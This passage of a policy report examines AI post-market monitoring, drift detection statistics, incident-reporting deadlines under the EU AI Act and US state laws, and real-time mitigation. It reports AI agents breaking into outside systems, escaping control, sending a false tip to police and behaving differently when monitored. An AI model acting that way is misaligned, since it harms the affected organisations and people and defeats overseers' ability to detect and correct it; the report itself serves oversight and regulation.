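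Complaints reach the provider indirectly. A family whose ambulance came late will write to the dispatch centre or the hospital, not to the company whose software ranks emergency calls. The company can learn from the complaint only if the centre checks whether the software ranked that call and forwards the complaint.

Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data, as part of a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The clause on adopting remedies refers only to risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable. A risk becomes known once monitoring uncovers it, so the provider would have to deal with it at the next review. Recital 155 of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that monitoring is especially important for systems that continue to learn after release, since their behaviour can change without anyone issuing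 an update.

### Signs of trouble that come early

The provider can run the quickest checks without knowing whether a ranking was right. For example, it can look for drift by comparing this month's inputs with those from a reference period, such as the calls in its original tests.

One common measure is the population stability index, which banks use to check credit-scoring models. The provider sorts calls into categories and compares the share in each category during the reference period, *e*ᵢ, with the share now, *a*ᵢ. The index is the sum, over all categories, of (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ). It is zero when the shares are identical and rises as the differences between them grow.

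Suppose that 80% of the reference calls had clear sound, 15% had fair sound and 5% had poor sound. After the phone network changes, the shares are 65%, 20% and 15%. The three terms are about 0.03, 0.01 and 0.11, which gives an index of roughly 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. The value here falls between the two, so somebody should listen to a few of the poor-quality calls and check how the tool ranked them.

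This test can give a result within days because it uses every call. Its weakness is that a change in inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. A heatwave may bring thousands of unusual calls that the tool handles well. In the earlier example, an update made the tool give too little weight to slurred speech, but the callers had not changed, so a test of inputs would have missed the problem.

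Checks on the tool's outputs would have been more likely to catch the problem. The provider could track the share of calls that the tool puts in the top category, or run the same few thousand old recordings through each new version and examine every call whose rank changes. Neither check would prove that the new rankings are worse, but both would help the provider decide what to investigate.

### How long it takes to confirm a decline

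To find out whether the tool has become less accurate, the provider needs to know how the calls turned out. In this example, drift has lowered the share of life-threatening calls that the tool puts in its top category from 90% to 84%. The provider has to examine enough life-threatening calls to distinguish a real decline from chance variation.

The number depends on how often the provider is willing to be wrong. A one-sided 5% test looks only for a decline, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the true rate is still 90%. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a decline to 84% four times out of five. On the normal curve, the corresponding cut-off points are 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations from the mean, and the required number of life-threatening calls is

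*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.84 × 0.16)) / (0.90 − 0.84)]² ≈ 180.

A tool that is working properly would catch 162 of 180 such calls on average. The provider would raise the alarm if the tool caught about 155 or fewer.

Life-threatening calls are rare, however. If they make up 2% of the total, the provider needs about 9,000 calls to find 180 of them. A dispatch centre that receives 100 calls a day would take 90 days to reach that number, and five such centres pooling their data would take 18 days.

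Pooling also reduces the harm that occurs before the test is complete. A six-point decline causes about 11 additional misses in every 180 life-threatening calls. If the five centres test separately, each needs its own 180 calls, and together they will have about 54 additional misses by day 90. If they pool their data, they will reach 180 calls by day 18, with about 11 additional misses.

The 18-day estimate applies only if all five centres have the same problem. If a new phone network has affected only one of them, the pooled rate falls from 90% to 88.8%, and the same formula requires about 4,000 life-threatening calls. The five centres would need 400 days to receive that many, while the affected centre could detect the decline from its own calls in 90 days. The provider should therefore run the test on the pooled data and on each centre separately.

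Small declines are much harder to confirm. Confirming a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 670 life-threatening calls, or 335 days at a single centre. Each repeat of the test also adds another 5% risk of a false alarm. Five centres that pool their data and test every 18 days would run about 20 tests a year, and could expect one false alarm a year even if the tool's performance had not declined. A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real decline.

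### When the right answer arrives late

All of this assumes the provider knows which calls were life-threatening. At the 20,000 calls a day in the earlier example, 180 life-threatening calls would come in within half a day, but hospitals would take much longer to confirm them. Engineers call each confirmed answer a label. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

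Labels that arrive quickly may also mislead. A hospital can record a death on arrival, or a patient it sends straight home, within hours, while a difficult diagnosis might take weeks. A provider that calculates this week's accuracy from whatever labels have come in will include too many easy cases. It is safer to group calls by the date they were made and wait until most of the group has an outcome.

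The tool can also affect the labels. If it ranks a caller first, the ambulance arrives early and the patient may recover so well that the hospital notes describe nothing serious. If it ranks a caller last and he dies at home, he may never appear in hospital records. The calls with missing labels would then include some of the tool's worst mistakes, which is a good reason to check death registers as well.

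Where labels don't exist, people can create them. Clinicians could listen to a sample of calls and judge how urgent each one was. The sample must include calls that the tool ranked low, since those include the emergencies it missed. A purely random sample would take about 1,500 hours to review, because reviewers would have to hear about 9,000 calls, at ten minutes each, to find 180 emergencies. A design that takes less time might review every call where the caller rang back in distress, plus one in twenty of the rest. Each call from the second group would then count as twenty to keep the overall estimate unbiased.

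### Subgroups

The tool can work badly for one group of callers even if its overall rate is 90%, and detecting this takes even longer. If callers with a particular accent make up a tenth of life-threatening calls, a single centre would need 900 days to detect a fall from 90% to 84% among them, and five centres would need 180 days. Logs must be kept for at least six months, which is about 180 days, so a provider that kept them only that long would start deleting its first records just as five centres had enough data for the test. But the Act also requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which should justify keeping logs for longer, subject to data protection law.

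For some groups, the provider also needs information that it would not normally be allowed to use. Regulation 2026/1744 added Article 4a to the Act, which allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner, and must not pass it to other parties.

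The ban on passing data along makes pooling harder, because the centres cannot send callers' ethnicity to the provider. Each centre could probably still count the life-threatening calls from an ethnic group and how many of them the tool caught, then send only those two totals, which are all the provider needs for the test. But a total of one or two callers could identify someone in a small town, so the centres would have to withhold very small totals.

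### What people report

Automatic monitoring leaves many incidents for people to find. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents arose in running a computer service, so the share may differ for harm to patients. It could well be higher, because a server failure triggers alarms more readily than a bad ranking does.

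Reports have their own biases. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Others don't report problems because it is too much trouble or they don't know they can. For the emergency-call tool, one button that lets a dispatcher mark a ranking as wrong would probably produce more useful reports than a questionnaire at the end of a shift.

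Even good reports are hard to interpret as a trend. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how willing people are to report, how much they use the system, and how often each use causes harm. If complaints about the tool double in a year while the number of calls it handles triples, complaints per call have fallen by a third. The tool may have become safer, or dispatchers may have grown tired of complaining. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and use separately, and giving no answer when the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of a hundred. A provider with good logs can at least count uses exactly, which outside researchers usually cannot.

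### General-purpose models

Article 72 applies to high-risk systems. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the closest equivalent is Measure 3.5 of the code of practice. Providers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but it is voluntary, and they may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to gather information about a model's capabilities, behaviour and effects after release, and to use it to judge whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. A company that builds its own products on the model must monitor it there too. Companies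 must also give independent evaluators free access to their models.

The code goes further than Article 72 in listing methods, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither text specifies how to analyse the data. This omission matters more for a chatbot than for a single-purpose tool. The emergency-call provider can define a correct ranking, but a chatbot's provider must look for many kinds of failure in conversations on subjects as different as tax returns and suicide.

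Providers of large models handle the volume of conversations in layers, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs while the model is running. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine the conversations the fast ones flagged. Other monitors periodically search collected logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. People have to check the resulting alerts, and a more sensitive system produces more false alarms.

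Looking for patterns in millions of private conversations threatens users' privacy. Anthropic's Clio is one tool designed to reduce this risk. A language model summarises each conversation without its personal details, the software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups large enough to hide any individual. An analyst could learn that many people are asking about a certain medicine without reading what any of them wrote.

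The method loses detail by design. Rao and colleagues report that Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity. A handful of people planning something dangerous might be too small a group to appear. Clio also cannot establish why somebody asked a question, so a nurse and a poisoner who ask similar questions may end up in the same group. Removing names isn't always enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a study of real chatbot conversations in which tools for detecting personal information mostly failed to catch sensitive sexual content.

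### What providers cannot see

Often the evidence exists, but another organization has it. If the emergency-call provider built its tool on another company's model, the model's developer may see short transcripts without knowing that they come from emergency calls. The provider knows what the tool is for but not what happened to the patients. Rao and colleagues quote an index of developers' transparency, which found that developers learn how people use their models only if a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from a customer, and passes the information on. Logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and some business customers' contracts forbid sharing.

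Deployers also miss some AI use, because employees may use AI services through personal accounts even when their employer has approved a different tool. If a dispatcher enters details of a confusing call into a chatbot on her phone, the exchange won't appear in the logs of the centre or the approved tool's provider.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer receives no logs from these copies and cannot switch them off. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can still read public forums, publish a form for reporting problems and study the products that others have built on the model. These methods will find popular uses and public scandals, but they are unlikely to find a small company quietly using an old version to screen tenants.

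Providers may also have reasons not to monitor closely. Rao and colleagues record complaints about the expense, the lack of customer demand and the lack of incentives to report, and a company that finds a serious incident may have to report it. Article 72 partly addresses this by making monitoring compulsory, but without a required method, a provider can choose tests too weak to find much. An authority reading a monitoring plan should ask how large a decline the tests could detect, and how soon. By the calculation above, a small centre reviewing its own data once a month would have a poor chance of noticing a six-point fall from any one month's calls.

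AI agents are harder still to monitor, because they take many steps and often use other organisations' systems. Suppose the agent that suggests ambulance movements consults a mapping service and a hospital's list of free beds, then sends an ambulance to a hospital that is full. The decision looks reasonable in the agent's log, and the error is visible only in the hospital's records. Rao and colleagues cite research on large distributed systems which found that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. An investigator may therefore be unable to establish even the order of events. Some researchers propose giving each agent an identifier that other systems can recognise. No standard for this exists yet, and a third party might be able to identify an agent's user from the times and details of its actions.

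An agent may also act differently when it detects monitoring. Rao and colleagues say this makes deception harder to find, and report early promise in reading the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they act. Keeping that reasoning readable might mean accepting a slower or less capable model, a tradeoff that the researchers they cite call a "monitorability tax".

The Hugging Face breach and the takeover of the German wiki suggest that even the best-equipped companies miss a lot of what their agents do. Outsiders revealed both incidents, and the evidence was on other people's servers, where OpenAI's monitoring was least likely to find it.

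## Who must report, to whom and by when

A company that knows its AI system has caused harm may be legally required to tell an authority. Only some of these duties are in force as of December 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while the New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk has applied since August 2025. The EU duty for high-risk systems formally began in August 2026 but probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

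| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Publicity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident | Immediately once a causal link is likely; at most 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish | Set by each member state |
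| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | No duty to publish | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
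| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; in New York, those with revenue above $500 million | State authorities; in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No duty on the developer to publish the report | Civil fines; in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Provider of a service open to the public | The competent authorities | Illegal content or illegal use | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | No duty to publish | Penalties under China's data and cybersecurity laws |

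None of these laws requires the company to tell the people it harmed. A family whose relative died after a late ambulance might never see the provider's report. The family can complain to an authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, but they would first have to suspect that software played a part.

Each member state sets its own penalty for a late report, because Article 73 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to 3% of turnover. An authority might still fine the provider indirectly, since the list does include the duty to run a quality management system, which must have procedures for reporting incidents. The AI Office has a clearer power. Under an article that the European Union added in July 2026, it can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them, even one that is not on the list.

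### China and South Korea

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, mostly concern content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since November 2025, China has also required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. This requirement could cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers, but not a tool that gives a stroke patient too low a priority.

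South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and to submit the results of their safety work to the science ministry. This reporting duty covers the developer's safety programme and sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident.

### When the clock starts

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident "immediately" after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due "in any event" within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but a provider that finds a likely link on the second day cannot wait for that deadline.

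Suppose Article 73 fully applies and a patient dies on day 0 after the emergency-call tool gives her call a low rank. On day 3, a supervisor at the dispatch centre reviews the call, learns of the death and notices the ranking. On day 7, the provider concludes that the ranking probably delayed the ambulance.

The provider must report on day 7 at the latest. It may have to report sooner, because the threshold is lower for deaths and the duty begins as soon as the provider or the deployer suspects a causal relationship. If the provider's engineers replayed the call on day 5 and suspected the ranking, the report was due then. The supervisor's suspicion may even have started the duty on day 3, before the provider had heard of the case. To close this gap, the Act requires deployers to tell the provider of a serious incident immediately.

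A death must be reported no later than ten days after awareness. If the supervisor's awareness counts, the deadline is day 13. But the words "where applicable" might mean that it counts only when the deployer cannot reach the provider and has to file the report itself. On that reading, if the centre told the provider on day 4, the deadline would be day 14. A cautious provider would plan for day 13.

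Lawyers can also disagree about what "aware" means. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, describes the deadlines as starting once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a link or a reasonable likelihood of one. On that reading, the ten days would start on day 7 and end on day 17. This reading has some merit, because a serious incident is by definition one in which the system led to the harm, so a provider that sees no link does not yet know that it has one. But the outer limit exists for the provider that is still investigating. It would serve little purpose if it started only when the investigation succeeded, because it would not limit how long the investigation could take.

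If the patient had survived with a serious injury, the outer limit would be day 18, but a report would still be due on day 7. The outer limits matter more for other kinds of harm. If the tool had instead seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, a two-day limit would apply and would expire on day 5, before the provider found the likely link on day 7. The same limit applies to a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A hiring tool that rejects women in several countries might qualify, and its provider could have only two days from when an analyst calculates the disparity to check the result.

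For this reason Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. On day 5 the provider could say which version of the software was running, how it ranked the call and what the provider had not yet established. The authority has seven days from receiving the notification to take appropriate measures, so if the provider reports on day 7, the authority must act by day 14. National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not they have acted.

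Illinois requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and California requires one within 15 days of discovery, so the deadlines can fall more than 12 days apart. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer finds suspicious logs on day 0, forms a reasonable belief on day 2 that such an incident has occurred, and confirms it on day 11. The Illinois report would be due by day 5. If discovery means confirmation, the California report would be due by day 26, which is 21 days later. A developer subject to both laws will probably prepare one report and send it by the earlier date.

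### Reports on general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives these as follows: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a deployer's knowledge alone does not start them.

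The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company has to provide this only to the best of its knowledge, and must record what is missing. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The later reports add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, including data on near misses. A near miss does not trigger a report, but the AI Office can learn about earlier near misses from the reports on a serious incident.

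Companies may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. This suits agents that repeat the same behaviour thousands of times. Companies must keep the documentation for at least five years. act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts remain about whether this will hold in practice.

The Hugging Face breach shows roughly how demanding the code's five-day limit is. If OpenAI recognised its own agents on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the limit would have fallen on 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly identified them. A company could therefore need all five days just to establish that the attacker was its own model, but that is a long time for a victim that does not know who is inside its systems.

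### Which EU authority receives the report

A company that builds the emergency-call tool on somebody else's model reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the same company, or its corporate group, develops both the model and the tool, the company reports to the AI Office instead, under Article 75(1a). The European Union added this rule in July 2026, with exceptions for products covered by their own EU safety laws, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and certain systems of police forces, border authorities and banks. The AI Office also receives reports on high-risk systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

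Centralising the reports makes sense where one company controls the model and everything built on it, since a fault in the model may affect several of its products. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a patient dies in Portugal and the provider is based in Ireland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. Oddly, the clause does not require it to inform the Portuguese authority, though it presumably would.

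For an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports to infringements of fundamental rights. The manufacturer already has to report deaths and injuries under the EU's device laws. If the emergency-call tool counted as a medical device, its manufacturer would therefore report the patient's death to the device authorities, under rules that also set an outer limit of ten days. Article 73(9) similarly limits reports from providers that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

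These exceptions reduce duplicate reports but can split the evidence between authorities. If a tool delays ambulances for everyone and delays them more for callers with a particular accent, the manufacturer might report the resulting deaths to one authority and the discrimination to another. The authorities would have to compare files to see that both harms came from the same fault.

### Do the EU duties for high-risk systems apply yet?

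The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending EU regulation took effect and postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the duties of their providers and deployers. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include ranking emergency calls and selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

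Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. Read literally, they have required providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems and report serious incidents since August 2026, even though the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply.

Published summaries do not settle when the reporting rules start to apply. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The European Commission also gave August 2026 when it issued its draft guidance, but that was before the postponement. The law firm Cooley tells companies in fields such as hiring and credit that their "full high-risk compliance obligations" start on 2 December 2027. This implies that reporting also starts then, though Cooley does not address Articles 72 and 73 separately.

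The literal reading is hard to apply. Without the classification rules, no company can say with legal certainty that it provides a high-risk system. The deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident is also in one of the postponed sections, so the provider's reporting deadline might start running when a dispatch centre learns of a death that it has no duty to tell the provider about. The amending regulation also moves AI in machines to separate rules that must reflect Articles 72 and 73, and sets the date for those rules at 2 August 2028 to match the other high-risk requirements. This suggests that its drafters expected monitoring and reporting to apply together with those requirements.

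Article 111(2), on older systems, provides a stronger argument. When a high-risk system was on the market before the new Chapter III date in December 2027, the Act applies to its provider and deployers only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A system that causes an incident in 2026 is already on the market and cannot yet have had such a change, so on this reading Article 73 applies to almost nothing until December 2027. No court has ruled on the point, but a provider that decided today not to report under Article 73 would have a good defence. It might still have duties under medical-device, data-protection or national law.

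The exemption for older systems will last well beyond 2027. According to the regulation's recitals, a company that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling more without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. An emergency-call tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt from the reporting duty for years, while a competitor's identical tool launched a month later would be covered.

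Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many dispatch centres are public bodies, so the exemption for our tool would usually end then. Cooley treats 2030 as a special deadline for public-sector systems in general, but it seems to apply only to older systems, because the sentence that sets it begins with "in any case" and appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market. If a centre bought a new tool in 2028, the tool's provider would have two more years to comply on Cooley's reading, but would have to comply immediately on the narrower one.

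The exemption may also discourage repairs. Suppose the provider discovers in 2028 that its old tool underestimates slurred speech, and that fixing this requires redesigning how the software processes sound. If the redesign is a significant change, the whole Act would apply to the tool, so the provider would have to weigh safer rankings against new legal costs. A small fix would probably not count as significant, but the regulation does not define the threshold.

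### Delays before anyone knows

Reporting deadlines control only part of the delay. How soon an event is detected depends on monitoring, and how soon it is then reported depends on the law and on how quickly the company acts. In the example above, the centre noticed the death after three days, and the provider reported it four days later. If the centre had noticed only on day 90, the provider could have reported as late as day 100 and still met the outer limit.

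The incidents of 2026 suggest that detecting an incident often takes longer than reporting it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May 2026. The researchers published their account on 11 September, at least 103 days later. Cutting a reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, but the deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident.

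Even then, the company and the outsiders may disagree about what happened. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. So it is debatable when OpenAI became "aware" of an incident, if there was one. A deadline that starts with awareness gives a company some reason to be slow to reach conclusions about its own agents.

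In another case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia. Police may not be able to tell from the message alone that software wrote it or that its contents are untrue, so the incident is detected only when somebody recognises both facts. After that, every hour matters, because officers might act on the tip. A report to a regulator within 15 days would not help a person whom the police had questioned in the meantime. The first call should go to the police, but none of the laws in the table clearly requires it. SB 53 comes closest, since its 24-hour warning can go to a law-enforcement agency, but only for a critical safety incident that puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

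Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a case from its tracker of OpenAI's agents in which an agent accessed the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The organisation that runs a portal may have a record of each visit but be unable to tell an agent from a person. The developer may have a record of what its agent did but not know whether the portal's owner had permitted it. Somebody has to combine the two records to detect the incident. Notification is also harder across borders. The reports in the table go to European, American or Chinese authorities, so an Australian agency would learn of the incident only if the company or one of those authorities chose to tell it.

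Both cases suggest adding a duty to warn the affected organisation directly and at once, separate from the fuller report to a regulator. The warning could be short, saying only that the agent was the developer's, when it reached the organisation and what the developer has switched off. Organisations would soon ignore a developer that warned every website its agents visited, so a rule could limit warnings to access that the developer has reason to think was unauthorised and to false statements made to emergency services or the police.

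### What the AI Office has done so far

On 31 July 2026, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving AI agents, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The reporting duty had taken effect a year before that, so it applied when the agents targeted RubyGems in May and broke into Hugging Face in July, although the AI Office could not yet impose fines.

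Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Not all recipients were suspected of involvement in an incident. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and adds that the Commission left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

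Each document was titled "Simple request for information". For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the amended Act uses similar words for a request that a company may decline, but any answer it gives must be correct. General-purpose models have their own rules, under which refusing seems riskier. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers can be fined for failing to respond or for supplying incomplete or misleading information. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request is "finable on its own". If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly and demand access to it, including its source code.

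The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. OpenAI had not yet reported the takeover of the German wiki either, though it later did. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which is plausible because the one incident it had formally reported was also the most severe. This does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, because the severity threshold is unclear and the Commission has not announced a finding.

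A second set of requests, in October, concerned the incidents themselves. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. The requests covered the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, the AI Office sent them after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

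The AI Office's question to companies about how many incidents there were suggests that some reportable incidents may not have reached it. It may instead want to know about events below the reporting threshold, but either way the duty to report has not given it complete information about incidents.

The Commission's statements describe requests for information, and no primary source shows that it has opened a formal investigation, though some press reports, such as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), said the EU was "investigating" the two companies. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. It cited a Bloomberg report that formal probes could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

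Any such case would have to resolve whether the Act covers models that escape from internal tests, which lawyers still dispute (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It would also depend heavily on information from the companies under scrutiny. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to follow its requests, if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They are right about the weakness, because the AI Office can punish a false answer only if it can detect it.

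### The federal process in the United States

The White House has demanded that AI companies disclose such incidents immediately. This demand can put great pressure on a company that wants government contracts or favourable rules, but it does not by itself create a legal duty. The United States has no general federal law that makes companies report AI incidents, though it has rules for particular sectors, such as those on automated vehicle crashes. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026 that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI agent breaks out.

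The federal process therefore remains voluntary. The October guidance on control incidents lets each company decide what triggers a report, so "immediately" is not a demanding standard. A developer that classifies an agent's visit to an outside server as insignificant can comply with the guidance and report nothing.

A federal standard could eventually replace part of the state system. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rule, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. The October guidance would be a weak candidate because companies would face no penalty for ignoring it.

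## How real-time mitigation works

Real-time mitigation limits the harm from a fault before anyone has removed its cause. Suppose an update makes the emergency-call tool push stroke patients down the list. Monitoring may reveal the fault, and someone may report it to an authority, but neither step restores a caller's place in the list. A supervisor can mitigate the fault by sending every call with slurred speech to an experienced dispatcher. The provider corrects the fault weeks later, once its engineers have worked out why the software misjudges such calls.

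The same measure can be either mitigation or corrective action. For example, withdrawing an update for a week while engineers investigate is mitigation, but withdrawing it permanently is corrective action.

### Signal, decision, action, check

Mitigation is a loop of four steps. A signal suggests something is wrong, a person or a program decides whether to act on it, the action changes what the system does, and a check shows whether the harm has stopped. If it hasn't, the loop repeats with a stronger action.

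Suppose three dispatchers mark a ranking as wrong between 1 and 2 a.m., when there is normally one such mark a night. The supervisor plays back the calls and hears slurred speech in all three. At 2.20 she routes every call with unclear speech to a senior dispatcher. At 3.00 she checks again and finds no more stroke calls at the bottom of the list, but six people are now waiting for the senior dispatcher, so she assigns a second one.

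Much of the delay in such cases comes from deciding what to do. A chatbot filter can act in a fraction of a second because the provider chose in advance how suspicious an answer must be for the filter to block it. A supervisor who isn't sure whether she may overrule the software could spend an hour trying to reach a manager. A dispatch centre can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on a limit, such as three marks in an hour, and on who may act when dispatchers reach it.

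The check is easy to skip because whoever switches something off tends to assume it worked. A centre that runs the tool on its own servers may keep using the faulty version for days after the provider withdraws it. Mitigation can also cause new harm, as the queue of six callers shows.

### From blocking an answer to shutting down

Providers and deployers have seven main actions to choose from, listed here roughly from mildest to most drastic.

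| Action | What it does | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Block an output | Withholds a single answer | One user rephrases the question or goes without |
| Slow or restrict use | Limits how often people can use a feature, or which people can | Some honest users wait or lose the feature |
| Suspend an account | Cuts off one customer | That customer loses the whole service |
| Hand over to a person | Has a human take the case or approve each step | Staff time and longer queues |
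| Switch off a function | Removes one feature for everybody | Everyone who used the feature loses it |
| Return to an earlier version | Replaces the current version with its predecessor | Users lose the update's improvements, including any repairs |
| Shut down | Stops the whole service | Everyone who relies on the service has to manage without it |

The order depends on who the customer is. Suspending an account is a limited measure against one person misusing a chatbot, but a drastic one against the company behind the emergency-call tool, which may have built its product on another developer's model. Emergency calls often involve overdoses and stabbings, and a filter without that context could easily mistake them for dangerous requests. If the model's developer then suspended the account automatically, the ranking would stop at once in every dispatch centre using the tool. The tool's provider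 should therefore ask for a contract that requires the developer to give a warning and a human contact before any suspension.

Handing over to a person works only if that person has time. If the tool passed 5% of 20,000 daily calls to senior dispatchers, and each took three minutes, the calls would take 50 hours of dispatcher time a day, or a little over six full shifts. Returning to an earlier version requires the provider to have kept it in working order. The provider should save the faulty version and its logs before switching back, since investigators will need them.

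### Why most alarms are false

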